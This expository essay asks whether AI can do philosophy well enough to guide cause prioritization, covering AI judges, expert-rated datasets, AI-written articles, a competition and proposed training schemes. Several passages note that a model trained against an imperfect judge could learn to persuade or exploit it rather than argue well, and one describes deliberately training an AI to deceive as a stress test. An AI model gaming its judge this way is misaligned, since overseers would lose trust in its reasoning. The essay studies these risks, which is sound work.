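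Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had produced. On average they accepted 32 percent of them. Opus 4.5, judging the same 60, accepted 60 percent. The reported disagreements make it possible to work out how all 300 human verdicts (five people judging 60 cases) compared with the model's:

| | Human accepted | Human rejected |
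|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 accepted | 84 | 96 |
| Opus 4.5 rejected | 12 | 108 |

A human agreed with 90 percent of the model's rejections of counterexamples but only 47 percent of its acceptances. A researcher with 100 objections of this quality could therefore use the model to throw out 40 and expect to lose about 4 that a person would have accepted. She would still have to read the other 60, and more than half of them would be bad. The AI filters in the outside red-teaming pipeline for GiveWell's research may also have accepted too many bad objections.

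The humans did not agree with each other very well either. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of humans, and was 0.42 between Opus 4.5 and the humans' majority verdict. So the model can tell better counterexamples from worse ones about as well as these philosophers can, but its standard for accepting one is much lower.

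One dispute was over whether children's make-believe is a counterexample to a definition of "game". Four of the five humans said that make-believe without rules isn't a game. Opus 4.5 accepted the counterexample and cited developmental psychologists and game theorists, but LMCA's rubric would give no credit for this appeal to authority. Everyone, including the model, agreed that a stressed professional poker player is a counterexample to "a game is an activity done for fun".

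More rounds did not help. In one version, three models from different companies took turns at random for 50 rounds. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but its accuracy, as rated by Opus 4.5, improved only a little in the first two rounds and then stayed flat. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48 to 9 percent. When Opus 4.5 played against itself, the share fell from 69 percent for the first counterexample to between 17 and 30 percent for the sixth through tenth. Opus 4.5 was also the judge here, so the true shares are probably lower.

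Valid counterexamples should become rarer as a definition improves, but here they became rarer without accuracy continuing to rise. Models kept revising definitions that the latest counterexample hadn't refuted, often by adding to a list of special cases. In the chains for "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles appeared and disappeared about four times per chain. Letting models see the earlier rounds made no difference.

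Drucker and Mahowald didn't test people under the same rules, and fifty quick rounds might not improve a philosopher's definition either. The models they tested are also at least a generation old. Even so, someone who wants help defining a term like "lock-in" would probably do better to run two rounds and read the results than to leave an agent working overnight.

### Training a better judge

Training can make an AI judge much less generous. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, and the expert ratings in LMCA. The model rated each critique with a single digit, without writing out its reasoning. Training on a few hundred critiques closed about half the gap on unseen critiques between this model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

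Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set included 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before training, the model rated 29 percent of the model-written critiques and 10 percent of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none of them that high.

The untrained model may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good argument. The dataset may also contain unusually deceptive critiques, because its makers used AI judges to help choose which model-written critiques to include. The experimenters reworded the critiques to test whether training had only taught the model to recognise a style, and the improvement remained. With Chinese translations, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on two of the five test sets, possibly because the experimenters stopped training early. In a follow-up on one test set, quadrupling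 the passes through the training data cut the ranking error from 0.076 to 0.053 in English and from 0.084 to 0.055 in Chinese. The untrained model's errors were 0.111 in English and 0.098 in Chinese.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* interprets this as a failure of elicitation, meaning that models can judge arguments better than they normally do. A small trial in the same experiment also suggests that reasoning has become more useful since 2025. Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.065 when it answered immediately and 0.050 when it reasoned first. If a few hundred ratings can improve a judge this much, the generosity of Opus 4.5 in the Counterexample Game is weak evidence of what AI judges will be like in two years. Developers could also use such a judge to train models to argue better, although the models might learn to exploit its weaknesses.

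However, the same expert supplied the ratings for both training and testing, so a model that learned her preferences would score as well as one that learned what makes an argument good.

### One expert's ratings

The same problem affects LMCA as a whole. Emery Cooper, who works on conceptual questions at Redwood Research, rated all but 16 of its 1,461 arguments. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so other people rated fewer than half of the arguments.

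Her ratings are careful, and other people's are close to them. In 2025, four researchers independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their disagreements, and were told to change a rating only because of an argument, not because the others disagreed. Before the discussion, each rater's ratings differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13, on a weighted measure of the gaps across the rubric. GPT-5, then the best model, differed by 0.17. After the discussion, only three large disagreements remained. This is good evidence that careful people can agree about the quality of an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion.

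One of the three was about whether being poor makes a person less free. The position is that it doesn't, because only interference by other people can take away freedom. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose legs the government removes at birth. According to the critique, it seems odd to call the first free to walk and the second unfree when both live under the same constraint. Three raters gave this critique 0.70 to 0.78 overall, and Cooper gave it 0.35. Cooper and colleagues attribute the difference to how compelling each rater found the example.

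Raters also had trouble deciding how much background knowledge to apply. One position compares choosing a deaf embryo in fertility treatment with deafening a newborn baby. One critique of it relies on a person-affecting view, on which an act is bad only if it is bad for somebody. On this view, choosing the embryo is not bad for the deaf child, who would otherwise not have existed. Many people find the view appealing at first, but it has well-known problems, and the raters did not always agree on how to weigh its appeal against them. A model with a high LMCA score will therefore have learned one group's judgment of how seriously to take the view. That judgment matters for cause prioritization. The view gives little weight to people who will exist only if we prevent extinction, so it would undermine much of the longtermist case for reducing that risk.

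Four of the six raters wrote the 2025 paper together, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results. The estimated ceiling of 0.85 also measures agreement within this group. To test whether other raters would differ, contractualists, Kantians and philosophers with no connection to AI safety could rate a hundred of the arguments about ethics. If their ratings matched Cooper's about as well as her colleagues' do, the scores would deserve much more trust on the questions that divide donors.

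### Judging an argument and finding one

A model with a high LMCA score can judge objections that someone has already written down, but philosophers also have to find objections themselves. For example, a model could recognise that Greaves and MacAskill's reply to the "washing out" objection is good without being able to come up with the persistent states it relies on. In the Counterexample Game, models had to find the objections themselves, and the humans rejected about two-thirds of a sample from the early rounds, when valid objections should have been easiest to find.

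Research also requires deciding which line of argument to pursue and when to give up on it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Frontier Risk Report* for February to March 2026 that agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts". Cooper and colleagues cite this finding as background to the index. METR added that, according to public anecdotes and its own results, agents were exceptionally strong where they could easily try many approaches and easily check their progress. Philosophers can easily try many approaches, and a good AI judge would make checking easier too. But an agent that tries a thousand arguments will also find bad ones that the judge rates as good.

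To test whether models can produce arguments, Cooper and colleagues ask one model for a new argument against one of the positions. They then show a second model the existing arguments with their expert ratings and have it rate the new one. They describe the second model's ratings as fairly accurate and hope to add a similar measure to the index, which currently uses LMCA only to test how well models judge existing arguments. The other way to assess whether models can produce arguments is to read the philosophy that AI has already written.

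## Has AI written philosophy that philosophers value?

In a well-known early study, published in 2023, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser tested whether a language model could pass for a particular philosopher. They put ten questions to Daniel Dennett, a leading philosopher of mind, and to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that they had trained further on his writings. Participants saw Dennett's answer to each question alongside four from the model and tried to pick out his. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), 25 experts on Dennett's work identified his answer only 51 percent of the time. People with no background in philosophy did little better than the 20 percent expected from guessing.

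The 51 percent score understates how well the experts did, because they had to pick the real answer out of five. Each machine answer drew about 12 percent of their choices, so they chose the real answer about four times as often as a typical fake. Even so, an old model often fooled people who knew Dennett's work well.

Imitation is a weak test of philosophical ability, however. A model trained on a philosopher's writing can sound like him by repeating positions he has already defended, and the participants were judging who wrote each answer, not whether it was true or new. A brilliant argument in an obviously mechanical style would fail the test. AI is now good at identifying writers too, but this doesn't show whether their work is good. Justin Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, describes a preprint in which frontier models could often tell from a single text whether a person or an AI had written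 it. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 56 percent of a set of private peer reviews (Weinberg, *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, 2026).

In 2024 Max Noichl, a doctoral student in philosophy at Utrecht University, had language models debate each other. He reported in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be: To orient ourselves in thinking* that the debates were extremely stereotypical and mostly repeated commonplaces. The models also struggled to apply a familiar form of argument to an unfamiliar subject and to stay consistent through a long argument. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (Ye, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports similar complaints from philosophers, who found the models too servile, passive and incurious.

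Noichl's tests were informal, and his models (including GPT-4o and Claude Opus) are now very old. One of his complaints was that models couldn't reliably answer which European countries start with Q. A few weeks later he used a newer model, o1-preview, to check his essay for typos, and its reply included the correct answer, that no European country starts with Q.

### An article written mostly by Claude

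In the summer of 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, published an article that Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a PhD student. He narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected some errors, approved the drafts and left the rest to Claude.

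The journal knew this when it published the article. According to Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"), Goldstein included a report on how he had worked with Claude, but only his name appears as author because the publisher doesn't accept AI systems as authors. His blog post about it drew more than 340 comments, and many critics called the article wordy, complicated and clumsy. Svensson replies that this problem isn't new in philosophy.

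A leading journal's decision to publish is some evidence of quality, but less than usual here because the editor in chief, Jason Brennan, described publication as an experiment, and Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, says the journal wanted to start a debate about what research is. Goldstein also did much of what AI has trouble with, such as deciding which thesis was worth defending and noticing when an argument had gone wrong. The article therefore shows that an expert working closely with Claude can produce publishable philosophy, but not what Claude would have written for a donor who couldn't supervise it.

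Less than two weeks after Goldstein's post, the journal prohibited AI-authored content. Seth Lazar, an associate editor, explained in a statement quoted in Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to spread knowledge but few to identify talent. This reason would apply even if AI-written articles were excellent. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* (2025) reports that the journal *Ethics* had already ruled out AI authors and co-authors. Because of rules like these, we can't infer much about what AI can do from the small number of openly AI-written articles in good journals.

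A good deal of AI text gets into journals anyway. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran an AI detector on nearly 12,000 published papers. He set it to flag 1 percent of material from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which predates ChatGPT, and it flagged about 12 percent of material from 2026. Roughly one of those 12 percentage points should be false alarms. He cautions in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) that the exact figure also depends on the detector and threshold.

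The detector looks for any text that has passed through a language model, so it can flag a paper whose author worked out the argument alone and then had Claude tidy the English. Noichl's result shows that journals often accept AI prose, but it doesn't measure how often they accept AI's ideas. Weinberg notes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (2026) that some referees now use AI to write their reports, so acceptance is also becoming a less reliable sign that a human expert approved of a paper.

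### What philosophers say AI did for them

William MacAskill has described using AI for a narrower job, formalising parts of a theory that needed mathematics beyond his training. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he credited ChatGPT Pro with an enormous uplift in formal analytic philosophy. The theory, called the "saturation view", belongs to population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. On this view, diversity is valuable in itself, so each additional copy of the same type of life adds less value than the one before. Forethought published *The Saturation View* in April 2026.

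The theory bears on cause prioritization. When Greaves and MacAskill compared bed nets with AI safety, they assumed that a population's value is the sum of the welfare in it. On the saturation view, 10²⁴ future lives could be worth far less than the sum of their welfare if many were alike.

Formalising such a theory lets other people derive its consequences and check it for contradictions. But a philosopher who gets help with mathematics beyond his training will have trouble noticing mistakes in it. Mathematicians or proof-checking software can look for those mistakes, but they can't judge the premise that diversity has value in itself.

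Jonathan Weisberg, a philosopher who works on formal theories of belief and evidence, makes the much broader claim that AI with a little human guidance can produce, in a few hours, the kind of papers that make up 95 percent of what philosophers publish. He adds that in some ways it does better work than he ever could (post quoted in Downes, *Philosophy Fumbles the Bag*, 2026). Lazar, who is less complimentary, writes that AI systems can "one-shot a superficially-plausible philosophy paper", meaning produce one from a single request (Weinberg, *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, 2026).

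David Strohmaier, who works in both AI and philosophy at Cambridge, says in *AI for Philosophy* (2026) that there are so far no well-documented cases of AI solving a philosophical problem. He says AI prose is often atrocious without massive revision, and that the models tend to dwell on minor technical points instead of producing innovative insights. He still expects AI to drive a significant portion of philosophical research.

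Weisberg and Strohmaier could both be right, because most published papers don't solve a philosophical problem either, and many just make a small point about somebody else's argument. AI could match those papers without producing an idea as useful as Greaves and MacAskill's persistent states, which changed the subject of the debate about the far future. One more average paper does little to help someone choose between causes, so Weisberg's 95 percent matters less for that purpose than the remaining 5 percent.

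Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building Pensatura, a system for people with decisions to make. It divides a philosophical question among AI tasks that look for sources, develop arguments and examine objections. It records the premises of each argument and, separately, a claim about how they support the conclusion, so that a later inquiry can challenge either. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) gives the example of an AI company deciding how much authority to give a research system that helped design its own tests. He calls the prototype more impressive than he ever imagined, and it already processes about 2 billion tokens (word fragments) a day. But he is asking philosophers to help work out what would count as success, so his praise doesn't yet rest on an agreed measure of quality.

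### The AI Philosophy Competition

The people giving these accounts chose which of their experiences to report. A competition now under way should provide less selective evidence. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, of the National University of Singapore, organised the first AI Philosophy Competition with funding from Forethought. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to generate most of each essay, with some human guidance allowed, and entrants had to submit a methodology report explaining how they produced the essays. Two years earlier, the contest on automating philosophy that Noichl entered drew 90 entries, only one of them obviously written by a language model, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*.

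The judges are philosophers, including David Chalmers, John Hawthorne, Hilary Greaves, Kenny Easwaran and Christian Tarsney. They will award prizes of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and can share out another $5,000 for creative methods. The results are due at the end of January 2027.

The judges' comments will matter more than the prizes, because somebody will presumably win first prize even if all the essays are mediocre. It would be especially informative if the judges said whether they would recommend an essay to a good journal. A judge saying that an essay had changed her mind would be even better evidence.

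Even an excellent winning essay might be weak evidence of what AI usually produces. Suppose people submit 200 essays and each has a 1 percent chance of being excellent. The chance that at least one is excellent is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. A donor who asked the same systems for one essay would have only a 1 percent chance of getting an excellent one, and she might not recognise it. Entrants may also have thrown away dozens of drafts before submitting. And they could choose topics that suit AI, while the donor has to ask about whatever her decision depends on.

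The methodology reports could help with this. If the best essays came from people who supplied the thesis and rejected bad arguments, as Goldstein did, the results would mostly show what AI can do for philosophers. If the essays came from a short prompt, or from an automatic process that other people could repeat on a new question, the results would be much more useful to someone without philosophical training. One commenter on the announcement predicted that the winning methods would only patch weaknesses that AI companies will soon fix, and would no longer make a difference in five years.

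The judges will know that AI generated most of every entry, because the rules require it, and they will have no human essays for comparison. The test would have been better if the judges had also read unpublished essays by professional philosophers, without being told which were which. A poor result would also be hard to interpret, because $3,000 may not attract the people with the best systems, and the models used will be at least three months old when the results come out.

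Brian Leiter, a philosopher who runs Leiter Reports, a widely read blog about the profession, has a different doubt. In *AI Philosophy Competition*, he calls the judges good but says the panel is skewed towards fairly technical areas, where one might expect language models to do better. He jokes that if AI essays in formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief and evidence) turn out to be as good as human ones, departments can stop hiring formal epistemologists.

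This skew is partly an advantage for cause prioritization. Greaves and Tarsney have worked on how to compare populations and how to act under extreme uncertainty, and whether bed nets rank above AI safety depends on both. An AI that did such work well would be useful to a donor even if it had nothing interesting to say about friendship or Plato. Leiter's doubt still applies to questions with little formal structure. An AI's success in formal epistemology would be a poor reason to trust its view on whether a future person can have a claim on our help.

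### Is philosophy about the answers?

In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Daniel Kaufman, a retired philosophy professor, says he thinks the enthusiasts misunderstand what philosophy is for. Some of them argue that nobody would care how scientists found a cure for cancer as long as it worked, so nobody should care how philosophers arrive at important truths. Kaufman replies that philosophy will never produce a set of agreed truths. Philosophers have disagreed about free will, morality and knowledge for millennia, and supposedly refuted theories return. He considers philosophy much closer to literature than to science, so it matters whose ideas they are and how that person expresses them. He also argues that subjects such as beauty and obligation presuppose human feelings, which software lacks, and that talking to other philosophers is an essential part of the work.

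In the comments, David Wallace separated the value of a philosophical work from the value of producing it. His example was *Elbow Room*, Dennett's book about free will. If the book is valuable mainly for what it has done for readers, most of whom never met Dennett, then an AI that can write books that good can do philosophy. Wallace thought AI definitely couldn't write such books yet and guessed, with little confidence, that it wouldn't any time soon. Another commenter, Mitchell-Yellin, added that using AI could spoil the value an author gets from writing a book while making no difference to its readers.

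A donor choosing between bed nets and hen welfare is a reader in this sense. She doesn't need an argument's author to have a distinctive voice or to have become wiser by writing it, because she can examine the premises and reasoning whoever wrote them. One long comment in the same discussion defended a limited role for AI, and another reader reported that a detector had classified it as entirely AI-generated. The commenter replied that even if the detector was right, no sentence became false and no inference invalid as a result. That reply is good but incomplete, because a reader also relies on an author for things she can't check, such as whether the author has left out a serious objection. For those things, it matters a great deal who or what wrote the text and how reliable they have been before.

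Kaufman's point about disagreement, which Rethink Priorities also raised, is harder for the donor to dismiss. Wallace thinks philosophy's record looks worse than it is, because questions stop being counted as philosophy once people make enough progress on them. For example, whether matter consists of atoms was once a philosophical question. But the donor's questions about future people and animals are still firmly within philosophy.

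Some commenters suggested that AI could help with more modest results, such as discovering that one view has an unexpected consequence or that two views are incompatible. One commenter, Jimenez-Cordero, compared this work to a kind of mapping that involves taking a claim, trying objections until one works, and then looking for a version of the claim that avoids that objection. He expects AI to excel at this because the main difficulty is the number of combinations. Noichl had already used GPT-4o in 2024 to make a simpler kind of map, extracting 6,059 positions from 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI and recording which authors argued for or against them.

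Such a map would help a donor even if the disagreements never ended. She could learn, for example, which changes to contractualism would stop it favouring bed nets over AI safety, though she would still have to decide how much weight to give contractualism. Kaufman's objection therefore counts strongly against asking an AI which moral theory is correct, but hardly at all against asking it what each theory implies.

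His argument about feelings also partly holds. An AI can learn a lot about human reactions from what people have written, but the donor still has to decide which reactions to trust, as with GiveWell's survey in Ghana and Kenya. Another commenter argued that thinking through an ethical question, alone or with others, changes a person's attitudes in a way that reading an answer does not. A foundation that adopts an AI's conclusion about hens without understanding the reasons may have trouble applying it to fish or defending it when the board objects.

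### Who would check the work?

In *Can we automate philosophy through AI? And should we want to?*, Spiegel (2026) raises two questions that can have different answers. To be useful to a donor, AI only has to do good enough work on the few questions her decision depends on, which is much less than automating all of philosophy. The evidence so far supports using AI for formal work and for drafting under an expert's supervision.

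Whether we should want to automate philosophy matters to the donor as well as to philosophers, who could lose their jobs or an activity they love. Those losses don't make an AI's conclusion about bed nets any less likely to be true. But while AI judges still accept too many bad arguments, the donor depends on people who can find the mistakes, and philosophers have traditionally learned to do this by writing papers and having other people criticise them.

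Lazar's reason for banning AI-authored articles therefore matters outside universities too. If publishing in journals no longer showed who can do good philosophy, a foundation would find it harder to choose its reviewers. Weisberg thinks that if the journal system ended, philosophers would lose little more than a few weak ways of assessing CVs quickly. He may be right about the journals, but a foundation would still need some way to find competent reviewers.

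Schwitzgebel, who ran the Dennett experiment, has another objection, to papers that an AI writes and a human merely "nods through". It matters to people who rely on experts. He doubts that even experts know everything that influences their choice of words. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) explains that an author who approves a sentence might have phrased it slightly differently, and so sends readers a different signal without noticing. Schwitzgebel does not conclude that philosophers should never use language models.

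Suppose a foundation hires a philosopher to report on the moral weight of hens, and her report includes the claim that a high weight is "plausible". If she chose that word herself, it reflects how confident she is. If Claude chose it and she saw nothing wrong with it, the foundation may be relying on Claude's confidence while thinking it is hers. The foundation could ask her to write the conclusions and probabilities herself before she sees an AI draft, and let her use AI freely for the rest.

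## How could AI become good at philosophy when answers cannot be checked?

Training an AI in philosophy the way developers train it in mathematics would require reliably grading millions of attempts. Nobody can do that, although a foundation can pay a philosopher to check a single AI-written report.

In mathematics, software can check proofs. If a model makes 1,000 attempts at a theorem and 10 of them work, the software accepts those 10 and rejects the rest, and the model can go on to harder theorems without anybody reading its work. Training on this feedback has probably contributed a lot to AI's success with famous open problems. Mathematicians have been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, since 1859, and this year an Anthropic employee announced a proof produced with Claude's help. Partly in response to this announcement, the Prindle Institute's *The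 Value of Human-Made Goods* asks whether things have value because a human made them.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 philosophical arguments, of which 10 are good, and a judge accepts 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. The judge accepts 9 good arguments and 198 bad ones, so about 96 percent of the arguments rewarded in training are bad. The bad arguments the judge accepts will also tend to be the persuasive ones, so the model learns to persuade the judge. Training on expert ratings has made AI judges less generous, but experts are slow and disagree with each other.

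In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for Forethought, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60 percent that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. One argument is that people already know things that nobody can verify, such as that stars go on existing after they leave the observable universe. Evolution made our ancestors clever for reasons other than solving philosophical puzzles, and some philosophical ability came with that. Developers who aim directly at clear thinking might therefore do better.

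A reader at Forethought objected that we know about the stars through physics, which rests on a great deal of evidence, and that ethics advances in the same way. This is right about the stars, and evidence also helps answer some questions that no experiment will settle, such as how much hens suffer in cages. But a donor who knew everything about a hen's experience would still have to decide how much that experience matters compared with a child's.

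Bentham's Bulldog places current models somewhere below doctoral students in philosophy and above most undergraduates. The essay's lower bound for future models is that they become somewhat better than the best human philosophers at making claims precise and finding objections. Such models might still disagree about ethics as much as philosophers do, so the essay considers three ways AI might go further.

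### Philosophy as a by-product

In the easiest case, developers would keep training AI mostly on tasks with checkable answers, and the AI would develop a general ability to reason that would carry over to philosophy, as it did in people. Bentham's Bulldog suggests supporting this by training models not to give sloppy answers and by building tests of philosophical skill.

Thane Ruthenis gave a theoretical reason to expect this in an essay that won $6,000 in the 2024 competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, describes philosophical reasoning as the search for new ontologies, sets of concepts that divide a subject into parts people can study separately. With a good high-level concept H, the details L₁, L₂ and so on should tell us almost nothing more about each other once we know H:

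P(Lᵢ | H and all the other details) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H)

For example, fever and anaemia often occur together in children where malaria is common. Once a blood test shows that a child has malaria, her fever is much weaker evidence that she is anaemic. "Malaria" is therefore a useful concept. "Phlogiston", a substance that chemists once thought was released by burning, was a bad concept because it needed a positive weight in some materials and a negative weight in metals, which get heavier when they burn.

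Ruthenis argues that any efficient, generally intelligent system will become a competent philosopher, because good concepts save computation. But he defines general intelligence as the ability to discover new concepts in any environment that has them. A system that could do most human jobs but not this would fall outside his definition, so the argument doesn't establish whether the systems companies build will be good philosophers. David Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan who helped judge the competition, thought Ruthenis had described one characteristic activity of philosophers and other theorists, rather than philosophy as a whole.

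Ethics is a harder case for the theory. Ruthenis treats moral philosophy as a search for the general values behind people's moral reactions, but concedes that somebody has to choose which reactions to include. He gives the example of leaving out violent criminals when working out what values a society wants to strive for. A more capable AI can find values that fit the data better, but that ability doesn't settle which reactions to include. For instance, the values that fit best will give caged hens little weight if the data include most people's indifference to them, and more weight if we exclude that indifference as a prejudice.

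Bentham's Bulldog raises a related worry, that reasoning may only make beliefs more coherent. One AI might start from the intuition that equal suffering matters equally, whoever feels it, and another from the intuition that only beings who can make agreements have moral claims. Both could remove every contradiction from their views and still disagree about whether the suffering of hens matters. At least one of them would be wrong and could not tell from its own reasoning.

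An AI might also lack the experience that some intuitions come from. If it has never felt pain, it may not be able to see for itself that pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that models learn many human intuitions from human writing, and that people could build conscious AIs to do moral philosophy if consciousness turned out to be necessary. Learning from human writing works well for the badness of pointless agony, because people agree about it, but it helps less with questions about hens, where people disagree.

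The evidence so far suggests that philosophical skill rises with general ability but does not follow it closely. For example, Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Fable 5 on the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

### A ladder of graders

Developers could instead train for philosophy directly, using each generation of AI to grade the next:

1. Human philosophers grade AI arguments on how good the reasoning is, trying to ignore whether they agree with the conclusion.
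2. Developers use the grades to train an AI that reasons somewhat better than most philosophers.
3. That AI grades its successor, which later grades its own successor, and so on.
4. Developers build several of these ladders and check whether they lead to the same conclusions.

This is a form of scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. It only works if graders can recognise better philosophy than they could write themselves. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they can, because it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was doing very good philosophy than to do it at his level. A reader at Forethought replied that this wasn't obvious. Parfit is also an easy case because today's readers can draw on decades of discussion of his work, while a grader on the ladder would have to judge new arguments that nobody else had examined. Claude Opus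 4.5 was far too generous when it judged such arguments in the Counterexample Game.

Small errors could also build up. Suppose each generation's ratings have a correlation of 0.95 with those of the generation before, and the discrepancies are unrelated. After ten generations, the correlation with the original human ratings is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. The AIs might now see things that the philosophers missed, or they might have come to favor clever nonsense. The philosophers can't easily tell which, because by then the AI's reasoning is supposed to be better than theirs. Mathematicians don't have this problem, since the same proof checker can test every generation's proofs.

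Even perfect graders might not produce agreement. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the ideal Kantian philosopher may be no better or worse than the ideal utilitarian, in which case graders could never choose between them by the quality of their reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a competent enough philosopher may see that some moral theory is true, just as a competent enough biologist can see that evolution is true. But biologists had fossils and the anatomy of living species to persuade them, and nobody has yet found anything comparable that would persuade a competent Kantian.

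Graders on the ladder would also need to find mistakes in long arguments. If an argument has 20 steps, and each has an independent 97 percent chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent. A grader who checked the steps one at a time might find each one reasonable. Gabriel Recchia's *Should we just be building more datasets?*, which won $3,000 in the 2024 competition, proposed training models to notice that something has gone wrong even when they can't locate the error. In algebra, you can put your solution for x back into the equation, and if the two sides don't match, you know you made a mistake somewhere. Philosophers can sometimes do something similar by showing that an argument leads to an absurd conclusion, but they often disagree about which conclusions are absurd.

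Recchia warned that models might become very good at finding errors in mathematics and logic without becoming good at finding them in philosophy or economics. Of the datasets he listed, only two included labels for errors in reasoning from premises to conclusions, one in mathematics and one in logic. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) has since added five datasets with experts' notes on where long solutions go wrong. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language with a grammar based on logic. This is a wider range, but experts in all five subjects can usually tell whether an answer is right. We don't yet know whether the skill carries over to philosophy, but testing this would take fairly modest resources.

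### Methods with a track record

The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested testing methods of reasoning where answers are available, and then applying the best ones where they are not. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan and describes it roughly as follows:

1. Write several "epistemic constitutions", sets of rules for forming beliefs. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general principles.
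2. Train a different AI to follow each constitution.
3. Test the AIs on questions with known answers in mathematics, science and forecasting.
4. Ask the AIs that did best about philosophy, perhaps combining several of their answers.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman gave examples of possible rules, such as asking whether you would accept the same argument if it favoured the other political side, or writing down your hypothesis before looking at the data. He said that only around half of studies in prestigious journals replicate, whereas studies that journals accept before the results are known replicate about as well as they should.

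Shulman wants the rules to be few and simple, because an enormous rulebook could contain the answers to all the test questions, and a high score would then prove nothing. He would also train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules. If a very capable AI failed to deceive people this way, they could be more confident in an AI's answers when it followed the same rules.

Some of the tests could be almost as hard as philosophy. For example, developers could ask an AI that had only the data available in 1900 to predict quantum mechanics. Such questions are useful because the evidence at the time was suggestive but not decisive. However, there is only one history to draw them from. If developers correct a model's answer about quantum mechanics, they also give it a hint about nuclear weapons, so a later question about those is no longer a fair test. Shulman notes that the lives of millions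 of individuals provide plenty of independent data, but predicting who will get married doesn't require the same kind of conceptual leap.

The plan assumes that the best way to reason about checkable questions is also the best way to reason about uncheckable ones. This is plausible for much moral argument, because people often support their values with factual claims or bad logic. Shulman mentions the argument that women should be barred from a profession because they didn't want to enter it. If they hadn't wanted to, a ban would have been unnecessary. A good general reasoner would notice this whatever its moral views. It would also notice if somebody defended cages with false claims about how hens behave.

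But the tests can't show which constitution is better when two differ only on ethics. Suppose two have identical rules for science and forecasting, and one adds that a being's interests count only if it can make agreements. Both will get the same score, but only the one without that rule will favour helping hens, which can't make agreements.

The tests might even select the wrong attitude toward intuitions. In physics, experiments have repeatedly confirmed simple theories that contradict common sense, so a constitution that taught an AI to distrust its intuitions might score very well. But in ethics, intuitions about particular cases may be most of the evidence, and an AI that ignored them could accept a simple theory with monstrous implications.

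Bentham's Bulldog admits that the two kinds of question may need different methods, but argues that if this plan fails, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure an AI's answers were right. One Forethought reader thought we could do better by adjusting for those differences and by asking whether an AI's basic rules are plausible in themselves. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the AIs should also have to correctly answer philosophical questions on which we are confident. The reader replied that this leaves open how to decide which answers are right.

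Checking an AI's philosophical answers is hard because confident philosophers often disagree. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a probability puzzle in which a coin toss determines how often someone wakes up with no memory of earlier awakenings. Many philosophers would give the other answer with equal confidence. A test limited to uncontroversial questions, such as whether an argument is valid, would avoid such disputes, but it would barely measure how well an AI handles the contested questions that donors need help with.

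### When the models agree

Bentham's Bulldog would combine several of these methods and trust AI's answers where the methods agree. Agreement between very different approaches would be evidence that their answers are true, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the approaches really are different.

Suppose five models answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 70 percent chance of being right, and we think both answers are equally likely before asking. If the models' errors are independent and all five agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. But all five may have taken their answer from the same source, such as a popular argument in their training data, which is right 70 percent of the time. The table shows how this possibility changes the result.

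| Chance that all five models share a source | Chance that their unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 100% | 70% |

A 10 percent chance of a shared source raises the risk of error from 1.4 percent to about 13 percent. For language models, the chance is surely higher, since developers train them on much of the same text and reward them for similar behaviour. The AI peer reviewers and football forecasters in earlier experiments also repeated each other much more than independent judges would.

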